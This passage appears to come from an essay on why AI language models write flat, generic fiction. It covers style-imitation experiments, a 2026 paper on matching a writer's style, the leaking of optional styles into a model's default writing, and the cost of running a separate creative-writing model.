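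The argument for plain prose is a good one when a model is explaining a tax form, but it doesn't extend to writing a story about a funeral. Someone who asks for a story wants something other than quick information, and a model can easily tell the two requests apart. Developers could keep plain prose for explanations and still train the model to write better fiction.

The argument also assumes that people can get a different style by asking for one. In the excerpt experiment, models were given detailed instructions to imitate an author, but Pangram still flagged their prose as AI nearly every time. Those models are old, but Li and colleagues found that a 2026 model, before they trained it, was also poor at following a story's style.

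*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) describes a system that profiles a writer's habits, such as sentence length and hedging, and then revises a draft in several rounds to match them. Tools like this may help people who have writing samples to provide. They are less useful to a reader who would love the story about the second-cheapest coffin but has never read anything like it and so wouldn't know to ask for it.

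Optional styles can also spread to a model's default writing. When creature words such as "goblin" became more common under the "Nerdy" instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

A separate model for creative writing would avoid the leak, and Lambert expects someone to build one eventually. The difficulty is paying for it. He describes GPT-4.5 as a lightly tuned model with slightly better prose than its rivals, and says OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was too slow and expensive to run.
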